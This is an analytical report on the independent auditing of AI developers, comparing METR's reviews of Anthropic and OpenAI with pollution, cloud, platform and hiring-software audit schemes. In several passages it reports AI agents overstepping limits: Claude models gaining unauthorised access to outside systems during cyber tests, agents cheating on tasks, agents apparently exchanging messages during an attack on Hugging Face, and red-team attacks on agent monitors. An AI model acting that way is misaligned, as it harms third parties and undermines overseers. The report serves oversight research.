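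The main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The public can check very little of the reasoning because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removal and describe in general terms what was missing.

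Financial auditors also keep their working papers confidential, so it is not unusual for METR to publish a conclusion without all its evidence. But an oversight body can inspect a financial auditor's files, and no such body oversees METR. Readers have to rely on METR's good reputation, which is not a substitute for inspection.

The terms improved over the year. In May, Anthropic could block a review completely. By November, it could only remove information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on what was removed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

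### A fourth incident at Anthropic

Preparing for a review led Anthropic to discover an incident it had missed. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while staff were assembling transcripts for METR, they noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

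Anthropic might have found the missing transcripts eventually, but it had already searched once and published the result. It looked again because it had to give the files to someone else. A company that expects outsiders to read its files has a reason to check that they are complete.

The same case also shows a risk of using outside evaluators. All four incidents happened in tests that one outside partner had built for Anthropic. The models were supposed to be in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake connected them to the real internet.

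### The UK AI Security Institute as a government tester

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, so it doesn't need developers' fees, but it does need their cooperation to test models before release. On 4 August 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and that the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. The test therefore showed how the model would act with few restrictions rather than what a customer would experience, and it also showed that a government tester can lose control of a test.

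Anthropic responded at the end of August, covering this incident together with its own. It blamed weak operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also announced changes to its security and alignment work. Because the response covered several incidents, there is no way to tell how much of this was due to the institute.

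### Testing without inside access

An outside tester can also work without a developer's invitation if it tests only products that anyone can buy. For example, a firm could run several companies' AI agents through the same 25 scenarios and publish how often each one cheats on its tasks. It might find that one agent cheats in 1 per cent of runs, another in 4 per cent and a third in 50 per cent.

Because every model faces the same scenarios, the results would be comparable in a way that METR's reports on OpenAI and Anthropic are not. The difference between a score of 1 per cent and a score of 50 per cent would also be too large to dismiss as a quirk of scoring. Small differences would be harder to interpret. If each scenario counts equally, a model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4 per cent, as would one that cheated 4 per cent of the time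 in all of them. A buyer whose work resembled the one bad scenario would want to know which of these two patterns was behind a model's score.

The firm would choose the scenarios and decide what counts as cheating, so a good score would mean only that an agent did well by the firm's own standard. A tester without inside access also cannot examine models that a company keeps to itself. About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so tests of this kind could have given OpenAI's products excellent scores that same week.

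### What a public standard would have changed

In the Lantern example, Calder worked from two published requirements, and an approvals office was waiting for its report. METR worked from seven negotiated questions at OpenAI, and from its own three criteria plus a company threshold at Anthropic. No office used METR's answers to make a decision. Readers still can't tell which of the two companies manages its risks better, because METR asked them different things.

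A public standard could have settled some matters in advance, such as what kind of evidence may support a claim of very low risk. It could also have put OpenAI's safeguards within scope whether or not OpenAI agreed. But it would have helped less in finding unexpected behavior. Nobody drafting a standard in 2025 would have thought to ask whether 1,200 agents were leaving each other messages. METR could follow the evidence to those messages because its questions were broad.

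These cases are weak evidence about separating auditing from standard-setting, because none compares auditors who write their own criteria with auditors who use someone else's.

### Who pays the evaluators, and what else they need

Commercial firms such as Schellman charge the AI companies they audit, taxpayers fund the UK institute, and METR relies on outside funders. METR's policy is to take no payment from developers for independent assessments, though it accepts free use of their models. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The $400,000 in credits from OpenAI is about 0.6 per cent of that, and METR spent the credits on studying OpenAI, so they probably give OpenAI little influence over METR.

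Access gives developers far more influence. METR acknowledges in its Hugging Face report that its work depends on good relationships with companies. Its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and this affected some of their decisions in drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions. METR stands by its main conclusions and is more candid than most auditors. Still, it faces the same pressure as Calder, except that it could lose the next invitation instead of the next fee.

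Limited access can also leave an evaluator dependent on what the developer supplies. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment that relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR approved it.

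*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a building that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably require METR to step aside. The point about authority is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and can end the arrangement.

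METR's reviews provide some check. METR told the public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that Anthropic had miscounted its own survey, when Anthropic could have blocked publication. But outsiders cannot see whether METR ever softened a finding to avoid a veto.

The best defence of voluntary access is that it produced findings nobody could have made without it. Without OpenAI's transcripts, outsiders would have known that Hugging Face had been attacked, but not why the agents joined in. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent and wants companies to record such incidents systematically and open the worst of them to independent researchers.

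A public investigator with legal powers could demand the same transcripts and also examine the safeguards and repairs that OpenAI kept out of scope. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the US. The commenter objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. Under legal compulsion, staff who fear a penalty may write less down and say less in interviews. But voluntary terms let OpenAI exclude its safeguards, and a developer with worse problems could choose not to invite anyone.

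### How often reviewers miss problems

Outsiders with good access do find serious problems, and the Hugging Face report is not the only example. In 2026 METR staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and later joined a Redwood employee to spend three weeks attacking OpenAI's. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and documented dozens of incidents in which agents misbehaved.

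These cases don't show what share of problems reviewers miss, because that would require a complete list of the problems there were to find. Developers who invite reviewers may also differ from those who don't. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall view of the risk in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and again in May and November 2026. The risk may have been low each time, but the absence of a catastrophe is only weak evidence of that, because even with a 5 per cent yearly risk, 19 years in 20 would pass without one.

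Anthropic's search for incidents is a rare case where a miss rate can be estimated, though for a developer rather than an outside reviewer. The first of two searches missed one of the four serious incidents now known. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 80 per cent, and this estimate leaves out any incidents that both searches missed.

A better measurement would require a known number of problems. For example, a developer could let a third party hide 20 false records among its files before the reviewers arrived. If the reviewers found 18, their detection rate for that kind of fault would probably be between 68 and 99 per cent.

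## Experiments on auditors: who chooses and pays them

To measure how often auditors report falsely, a team of economists in the Indian state of Gujarat had factory pollution measured again soon after the auditors' visits. At about half of the factories, they also changed who chose and paid the auditor. The old system resembled the one Illinois has chosen for AI, in that the state required the audit and the company hired the auditor.

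### Private pollution audits in Gujarat

Indian law limits what factories may release into the air and water, including a limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of chimney gas. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board enforces these limits at about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court decided that inspections were not working well enough and ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year, took readings and reported to the plant and the board.

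*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012) describes an audit system that was strict on paper. Audit teams needed four members with relevant degrees and a new certificate from the board every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. Proposals for AI auditing contain many of the same safeguards.

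But the auditors, the plants and the board all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $210, and the average price was about $510. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the study, cost around $850, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. Several of the most reputable firms had cut back their audit work or stopped doing it.

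### What the researchers changed

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. In 2009 and 2010, 233 randomly chosen plants used a reformed system, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. In the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them about $960 per audit from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat one in five of the readings, typically six days later. The auditors knew their readings might be checked, but not where or when.

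In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received about $1,120 per audit, the next quarter $850 and the least accurate quarter $745. Late that year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants in the old system, purely for research, so that the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

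| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about $510 on average | A central fund, about $960 on average |
| Particle readings just under the limit, in audits | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, in re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often audits than re-checks showed compliance, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

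"Just under" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the particle limit, when 59 per cent actually did, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to. The reforms cut false passes by about four-fifths.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at the plants the researchers assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms. This also makes it unlikely that auditors behaved better just because researchers were studying them.

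Laziness explains only part of the false reporting. Some auditors reported very clean plants as barely compliant, presumably because making up a safe number was cheaper than taking a sample. But auditors gave false passes most often for the pollutants the board was most likely to act on. An auditor who only wanted to save effort would have skipped the air samples, which cost the most to collect.

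### Separation without accurate reports

Separating the standard-setter from the auditor is not enough to make an auditor's findings accurate. In both groups of plants, public authorities set the limits and private firms checked compliance, yet the reports under the old system were badly wrong. The reform kept that separation and changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work.

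The experiment doesn't show whether separation helps, because the researchers never varied it. Public inspectors might have produced better or worse readings than the old private auditors. A second experiment in Gujarat tested more public inspection, but alongside the private audits, not in their place. The researchers' final report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes how extra teams raised government inspections from 1.4 to 3.1 a year at randomly chosen plants. The board then cited those plants more than twice as often, but preliminary results showed no statistically clear fall in pollution.

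### Effects on pollution

Plants polluted less when their auditors reported more accurately. About six months after the last audit visits, pollution at plants in the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than at the others. J-PAL's later case study, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, reports a 28 per cent reduction. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, so the average depends heavily on a few extreme readings. In the 2012 analysis, capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduced the estimated effect by about a third.

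The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, from 57 per cent, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the board punishes violations. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution was roughly ten times the limit or more, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases just above the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit was unlikely to face these penalties even if its auditor reported honestly.

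### Why the reforms are hard to tell apart

The reformed system combined random assignment, central payment, re-checks and a fee well above the usual price, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that higher pay alone would not have produced honest reports, since an auditor could have kept the extra money. That is plausible, but a firm can hardly do $850 of work properly for $510, so a sufficient fee may still be necessary.

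Accuracy pay began a year after the other changes, so comparing audits before and after it started gives a rough estimate of its effect. After an adjustment for trends, auditors in the reformed system reported higher pollution once the bonus began, which is consistent with greater honesty. But they also reported more readings as compliant, which suggests the opposite. The evidence for the bonus is therefore much weaker than for the whole package.

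### A laboratory test of choosing and paying

*Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits* describes a laboratory experiment that comes closer to separating the effects of choosing and paying. Social audits check suppliers for problems such as poor working conditions. Volunteers, mostly aged around 20, played suppliers and auditors for six rounds. Each supplier was either good or bad, and the auditor judged which it was from a sample of plates, some of them damaged. A supplier earned more if the auditor reported it as good, while a non-profit organisation earned more if the report was accurate.

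In the paper's online appendix, Pensamiento and Valdés describe three versions of the game:

- The supplier neither chose nor paid the auditor.
- The supplier paid the auditor's fee of 60 tokens, but the computer matched them at random.
- The supplier saw how often each auditor had reported "good" before, chose one and paid the fee.

There was no version in which the supplier chose the auditor without paying.

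When suppliers could choose their auditor, auditors had a strong incentive to be lenient. The auditor that the first supplier picked had costs 50 tokens lower than the one it passed over, so keeping an even chance of being picked next time was worth 25 tokens. A wrong report had a 5 per cent chance of a 25-token penalty, an expected cost of 1.25 tokens. In terms of the inequality for Calder's false pass, the profit from leniency was 20 times the expected penalty.

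In the first study, of 100 auditors, those chosen and paid by suppliers reported "good" 74 per cent of the time. The figure was 60 per cent when suppliers paid the auditors but did not choose them, and 64 per cent when suppliers did neither. The difference between the last two figures could easily be due to chance. The evidence was equally favourable in all three versions.

A second study, with 90 auditors, halved the cost saving from being picked. The overall rates were closer, at 69, 64 and 62 per cent, and the differences were no longer statistically significant without further adjustment. But when the plates suggested a supplier was probably bad, auditors still reported "good" 42 per cent of the time if the supplier had chosen and paid them, compared with about 20 per cent in the other versions. This gap was statistically significant when the evidence against the supplier was strongest.

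The chosen auditors were no more likely than the others to believe that their supplier was good, but they were more willing to say so in a report. Leniency was greatest among auditors who said they felt an obligation to the supplier, which Pensamiento and Valdés interpret as reciprocity. If that is right, better training in reading evidence would probably not remove the extra leniency, because it did not come from a more favourable view of the supplier.

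Suppliers also shopped for favourable verdicts by choosing lenient auditors more often, as theory predicts. In the first study, auditors who had reported "good" more than 80 per cent of the time won the first supplier's business in 65 per cent of rounds, compared with 34 to 42 per cent for stricter auditors.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The finding that payment alone is harmless may not hold for real audits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2015) analysed nearly 17,000 supplier audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid. However, a supplier that pays may also influence who gets the next contract, which the laboratory rules prevented. The real audits also differed in other ways, so they can't establish that payment caused the leniency.

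In 2011, Italy stopped letting mayors appoint the auditors of their towns' accounts and began assigning auditors at random. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that the affected towns improved their budget balances and repaid more debt. The effect was largest where mayors were most likely to have captured their auditors, and it was also larger where auditors had more expertise. The study measured the towns' finances, not the accuracy of the audits, but the improvement suggests that the new auditors were stricter.

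### How far this applies to AI auditors

An AI auditor faces the same temptation as an auditor in Gujarat, but a false report would often be harder to detect. In Gujarat, the colleges could check a report by putting a probe in the same chimney six days later. Orrery changes Lantern's model about every 40 days, so a second team would need a saved copy of the version Calder tested. It could then hold another 1,000 conversations of the same kind. If Calder reported its 984 successes honestly, the second count would fall within about 11 of 984 in 19 cases out of 20, so a result of 950 would need explaining.

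Re-checks work less well for findings that depend on judgement. For example, METR concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models was very low, and a second team could not check this by repeating a measurement. Another group of experts might disagree even if both groups were honest and careful.

Planted faults, such as hidden false records, could test auditors in these cases. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical version, in which an owner slips an extra $20 into a cash register to see whether the cashier reports it. They considered this impractical in Gujarat because it would have meant asking factories to pollute more. It would be much easier in AI. An accreditation body could arrange for Calder to receive a copy of Lantern that fails to give the crisis line when users write in slang, and no real user would ever talk to that copy.

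The small number of qualified AI auditors is a bigger obstacle to random assignment. Gujarat had 42 working audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only four firms could audit Orrery and two of them also sold it consulting services, the draw would be between the other two, and Orrery could easily stay on good terms with both. Auditors also need months to learn how a frontier developer works, so assigning a new one every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of about five years for complex companies, with auditors replaced sooner if their work is very poor.

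AI providers also control auditors' access in a way that a textile mill doesn't. A randomly assigned auditor could have received the same partial set of transcripts that OpenAI first gave METR. Barring providers from choosing their auditors would therefore achieve little unless the rules also guaranteed access.

Even accurate AI audits might change behaviour less than the Gujarat audits did. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten, so the worst polluters had good reason to fear an honest report. In Illinois, a bad audit cannot block a model's release, and the fines are small for a large developer.

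The laboratory results apply less directly to real audits because the auditors were young volunteers playing for tokens. Real auditors might be stricter out of professional pride, or more lenient when a contract is worth millions. The game also didn't let auditors choose how much effort to put into gathering evidence, so it can't show how thoroughly they would investigate.

### Design features that the evidence supports

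The best-supported change is to stop providers from choosing their auditors. The Italian reform and the laboratory experiment both support this, and random assignment was part of the set of reforms that worked in Gujarat. Providers could still pay for the audits. Gujarat extended random assignment across the state in 2015. Software makes the assignments, so neither the auditors nor the board can choose who audits whom, and plants pay a fixed fee (J-PAL describes the scheme). India's national Environment Audit Rules also require random assignment, according to TaxTMI, an Indian tax and legal information site. These schemes suggest that random assignment is practical at scale, though they don't show that reports stay accurate.

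Unannounced re-checks come next. Only the Gujarat experiment tested them, as part of a package, but unlike random assignment they address careless work as well as dishonesty. They cost about $180 per plant per year, or 19 per cent of the audit fee. At the same proportion, re-checks for a limited AI audit, which Brundage and colleagues price at $300,000 to $600,000, would cost roughly $55,000 to $115,000. The organisation that repeats the tests should not compete with the auditor for clients, since it could then gain from finding fault.

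The case for a central fund is weaker, because the laboratory auditors were no more lenient when the supplier paid them but did not choose them. A simpler rule might be enough, in which a public body sets a fee that covers the work and the provider must pay it whatever the auditor finds. This rule would have prevented the $210 audits in Gujarat and would stop a provider from withholding the fee after a bad report.

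## Audit records from cloud services, online platforms and hiring software

Three working schemes resemble AI auditing more closely than the Gujarat audits do: the US government's approvals of cloud services, the EU's yearly audits of large online platforms, and New York City's bias audits of hiring software. In Gujarat, the researchers could test an audit by measuring the same chimney again. Nobody routinely repeats the auditors' work in these three schemes, but government reviewers, academics and a state comptroller have reviewed some of it, and a few companies have explained how they reacted. None of these reviews measured whether the audits raised public trust.

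### How a cloud service gets federal approval

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) divides the work almost exactly as Lantern's scheme does. The Obama administration created it to stop agencies from each vetting the same cloud service under their own reading of the rules. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the security controls, and accredited private firms test services against them. Officials decide whether to authorise a service, and the public FedRAMP Marketplace website lists the results.

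*FedRAMP Authorization Paths* describes the traditional route, which has four main steps:

1. An accredited assessor tests the provider's security controls.
2. The provider sends the assessor's report, its own security plan and a list of unfixed problems to an agency that wants the service.
3. The agency reviews this package and, if it accepts the risk, gives the service an authority to operate.
4. FedRAMP's own staff review the package and list the service, so that other agencies can use it without starting again.

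FedRAMP has proposed that providers report what they spend on assessors, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Those figures might expose suspiciously cheap audits, like the $210 reports in Gujarat, but providers would still choose and pay their assessors.

### The approval of Microsoft's GCC High

The best-documented failure involves Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reconstructed the case from internal memos, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

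An assessor and the Justice Department had both reviewed Microsoft's GCC High before FedRAMP's staff received it in April 2020. The staff asked for diagrams showing where the service encrypts data as it moves between servers. They spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft, but never got the diagrams. They ended the review in October 2023. A new director restarted it in 2024. His team got through only two of the many services in GCC High and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised the product anyway on 26 December 2024 and warned agencies that it carried unknown risks.

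FedRAMP approved GCC High because agencies already depended on it. Its rules let them use the service during the review, and the Marketplace listed it as "in process", which amounted to free advertising. After almost five years, a refusal would have disrupted several departments. An approving body for AI could easily face the same problem if agencies adopt a chat service first and review it later. Barring use until approval would prevent this but would slow adoption.

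ProPublica also reports that two assessors, Coalfire and its replacement Kratos, told FedRAMP privately that they could hardly get the information they needed from Microsoft. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on bad news in confidence if they were unwilling to put it in a report their client would read. Similarly, in the laboratory experiment on social audits, auditors chosen by a supplier held much the same beliefs as other auditors but reported more favourably. Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and says that Microsoft supplied all the required diagrams. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, says assessors should record such problems as formal findings.

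Kratos may have had a second conflict of interest. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had enlisted the firm to guide it through the initial authorisation and then to do the yearly assessments. If that guidance included advice on how to pass, Kratos later checked arrangements it had helped to make.

Microsoft's main defence is that no standard specified how detailed the diagrams had to be. Its representative also argued that FedRAMP should accept the assessors' answers because it approves the assessors. The first point is fair, since a provider should be able to find out in advance what evidence it must supply. But FedRAMP's staff told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided this level of detail. And if officials had accepted the assessors' reports, nobody would have formally recorded how little the government knew about the product.

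The case shows that an assessor can recommend a service that government reviewers cannot vouch for, even with a public standard, accreditation and a separate approving body. It doesn't show how often this happens, because reporters look for bad cases and nobody has published an error rate for FedRAMP's assessors. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes, found that some agency reviews were poor, and FedRAMP had authorised many of those packages despite missing details. Chinese hackers broke into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft service that FedRAMP had authorised, but a break-in alone does not prove that an assessor made a mistake.

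There is more evidence that FedRAMP affected what agencies bought than that it improved providers' conduct. Microsoft says that it fixed, "where possible", the problems reviewers found. But it stopped using engineers based in China to maintain Defense Department systems only after a ProPublica article, not because of an assessment. Prosecutors allege that a former Accenture employee hid a cloud product's deficiencies from its assessors. She has pleaded not guilty, and Accenture, which reported the matter itself, faces no charge. If the allegation is true, the audit made conduct worse, because someone staged a demonstration for it.

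As for trust, agencies and defence contractors increasingly relied on GCC High while FedRAMP's reviewers still doubted it. Many of these professional buyers lacked the staff to check the product themselves. Members of the public whose records it holds probably never heard of the review.

### FedRAMP 20x and the arrival of chat services

In 2025 FedRAMP began to replace this paperwork with a process called 20x. Providers show that they meet a set of Key Security Indicators, using data that software can check where possible. *FedRAMP History and the Road to 20x* gives a target of about three months from submission to authorisation, compared with 12 to 18 months under the old process. Providers no longer need an agency to sponsor them, and continuous automated checks replace the yearly assessment.

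The first pilot ran from May to August 2025, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 (Archive)*. *FedRAMP 20x Implementation* reports that providers made 26 submissions, 12 of which led to authorisations at the lowest of the three security levels. Three more providers, which FedRAMP had prioritised because they offered AI services, completed the process in January 2026. Before that, agencies had mostly got generative AI as a feature of large, already approved cloud platforms, as they did with OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure.

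Like SOC 2 reports, these authorisations cover the security of the system around the model, not the model's answers to users. The lowest level is meant for data whose loss would do limited harm, so authorisation at that level is a poor reason to trust a chat service with medical or police records.

Continuous checks suit AI services because the services change often, but the data come from the provider's own systems, so someone still has to confirm that the data are complete. Elevate's *FedRAMP 20X Assessment* explains that assessors under 20x validate the evidence without giving a pass or fail, and agencies decide whether to accept the risk. In FedRAMP's recap of the second pilot, assessors liked the collaboration but were unsure how deep their testing should go. This is the same gap in the standard that Microsoft complained about, but it now affects the assessor's tests rather than the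 provider's diagrams.

The agencies that now make the decision often lack people to read the evidence, and FedRAMP has only about two dozen staff and a $10 million budget. The General Services Administration told ProPublica that the programme's role is to give agencies sufficient information, not to determine whether a service is secure enough. FedRAMP (2025) reports that it cleared its backlog and cut the final review to under 30 days, but these gains in speed do not show whether the approvals are right.

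### How auditors grade large online platforms

Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), every online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must commission an outside audit at least once a year. Zornetta (2026) calls this requirement one of the law's most significant innovations, because outsiders had long been unable to verify what platforms disclosed about themselves. The platform picks and pays the auditor, but the fee must not depend on the result.

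The auditor grades compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it can't reach a conclusion, it issues a disclaimer. One negative grade makes the overall opinion negative. The platform must respond to the auditor's recommendations in a separate report, and it has three months after receiving the audit to publish the results, as the European Commission explains.

In the second round of audits, published in late 2025, 19 of the 21 platforms that published a report received a negative overall opinion, according to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The article appeared in Compact, the journal of KPMG, which audits some of these platforms. Only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive opinion.

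Yet KPMG (2026) found that 79 per cent of the grades for individual duties were positive, 15 per cent were positive with comments and 6 per cent were negative. The two results are compatible because each platform has many duties. If an auditor grades 40 duties and each has an independent 6 per cent chance of a negative grade, the chance of at least one negative grade is about 92 per cent. A user therefore learns very little from the overall opinion, since a platform that missed one paperwork rule gets the same opinion as one that ignored risks to children.

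The share of negative grades fell from 11 per cent in the first round to 6 per cent in the second. KPMG presents this as steady improvement. Platforms may well have fixed problems that auditors found, but they may also have learned how to document their compliance. Four platforms also had their first published audit in the second round. The share can also fall when an auditor that withholds judgement replaces one that gave negative grades, as happened at X.

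### X's change of auditor

The DSA's broadest duties are to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content and harm to public health or elections. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), Albert examined how auditors graded compliance with these duties in all 19 first-round reports. Most gave positive grades, usually after checking that the platform had a documented process. Where they made recommendations, they tended to ask for clearer policies or better records.

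FTI Consulting, which audited X, was the only auditor to give negative grades on these duties. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, content moderation and advertising affected the risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but could not produce it. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, saying the Commission was still investigating and might interpret the law differently. X then hired another firm, BDO, for the second round.

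BDO gave no conclusion on the duties that the Commission was investigating. It was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The stated reason is that the Commission may hold evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Their caution is understandable, but auditors always work with incomplete evidence and can say so. If they withhold conclusions during investigations, which can last for years, audits will be missing conclusions where they would matter most. Before its first AI audits in 2028, Illinois could decide whether auditors may withhold conclusions during an investigation by the Attorney General.

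X may have changed auditors for other reasons, and changing auditors regularly can protect their independence. Platforms also don't drop auditors over every bad grade. In the first round, every platform except Wikipedia received at least one negative grade, but only X and AliExpress had switched auditors by the second. Still, the one firm that gave negative grades on the hardest duties lost its client a year later, and other auditors will have noticed.

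### Audit opinions and Commission decisions

In theory, the Commission's investigations could serve as a second check on what the audits assessed. The table compares its actions with the first-round grades on systemic risk.

| Platform | Auditor's conclusion on systemic risk | What the Commission did |
|---|---|---|
| X | FTI: negative on some duties | Fined X €120 million in December 2025 over advertising transparency and verification badges; the systemic-risk case was still open |
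| AliExpress | KPMG: disclaimer | Fined AliExpress €550 million |
| TikTok | KPMG: disclaimer | Accepted binding commitments on advertising transparency |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY: disclaimer | Issued a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the DSA |

The comparison can't produce an error rate, because auditors mostly gave no verdict where the Commission was investigating. They did give one for X, but the Commission's fine concerned other duties. The lack of a Commission case against the remaining platforms doesn't confirm their good grades, since officials can investigate only a few companies at a time. Scott (2026) reports in *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* that the fines totalled €870 million by December 2026. Two Chinese shopping platforms, AliExpress and Temu, accounted for 86 per cent of that total. Temu's report was one of two missing when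 the others came out in late 2025.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how EY and KPMG had checked the same three duties at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, using the public versions of the first audits. One duty bars platforms from showing minors advertising based on profiling if they know "with reasonable certainty" that the users are under 18. At Meta, EY took "reasonable certainty" to mean the age that users had stated. At YouTube, EY reported that the company sorted adults from minors with reasonable accuracy, but published no accuracy figure or method. A parent could not learn from either result how many 12-year-olds the platform treats as adults.

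Another duty is to let users change how the platform recommends content. TikTok got a worse grade on it than the other platforms, partly because its auditor, KPMG, was more candid. KPMG wrote that it couldn't confirm that the controls had worked throughout the year, because it lacked evidence on all the changes TikTok had made to its systems. EY reached positive conclusions about the controls on the other platforms, although Solarova and colleagues think it faced comparable difficulties. Readers who compared the grades would have mistaken a difference between auditors for a difference between platforms.

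The auditors relied mainly on documents, interviews and inspection of the controls. Solarova and colleagues would have liked them to use fake accounts too, for instance by posing as a 15-year-old and recording the advertisements that appear. The researchers could not see the confidential annexes, so the auditors may have done more technical testing than the public reports describe. But the standard itself is at fault for not specifying how much evidence is enough. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that platforms defined some of the benchmarks for their own compliance. The Commission has since filled one gap. Under its July 2025 guidelines, platforms can no longer rely only on the age users state when protecting minors.

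There is little direct evidence that the audits changed how platforms behave. X rejected its auditor's main recommendations, and TikTok made its commitments to the Commission rather than to its auditor. Other platforms say they acted on recommendations, but these claims are self-reported, and the recommendations were often about paperwork. The process has also done little to inform users. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026), Scott and Jahangir describe the third round of reports as lengthy, legalistic and often hard to understand, and they built an AI search tool to help people read them.

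### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It is the first generative AI service in the DSA's strictest tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI's new duties, including the yearly audit, start in January 2027. The first platforms published their audits about 15 months after their duties began, so on the same timetable ChatGPT's first audit would appear in spring 2028.

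It is not yet clear how much of ChatGPT the auditor will examine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations don't use that function. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission has not decided whether it does. If the Commission decides that it does not, an auditor could examine how ChatGPT picks its news sources but not how it answers a user who mentions suicide.

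### The ratio that New York requires

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers that use certain automated tools to screen job candidates. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the employer or the result.

The central measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 30 per cent of white applicants and 26 per cent of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.87. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer could comply while using a tool with a ratio of 0.3.

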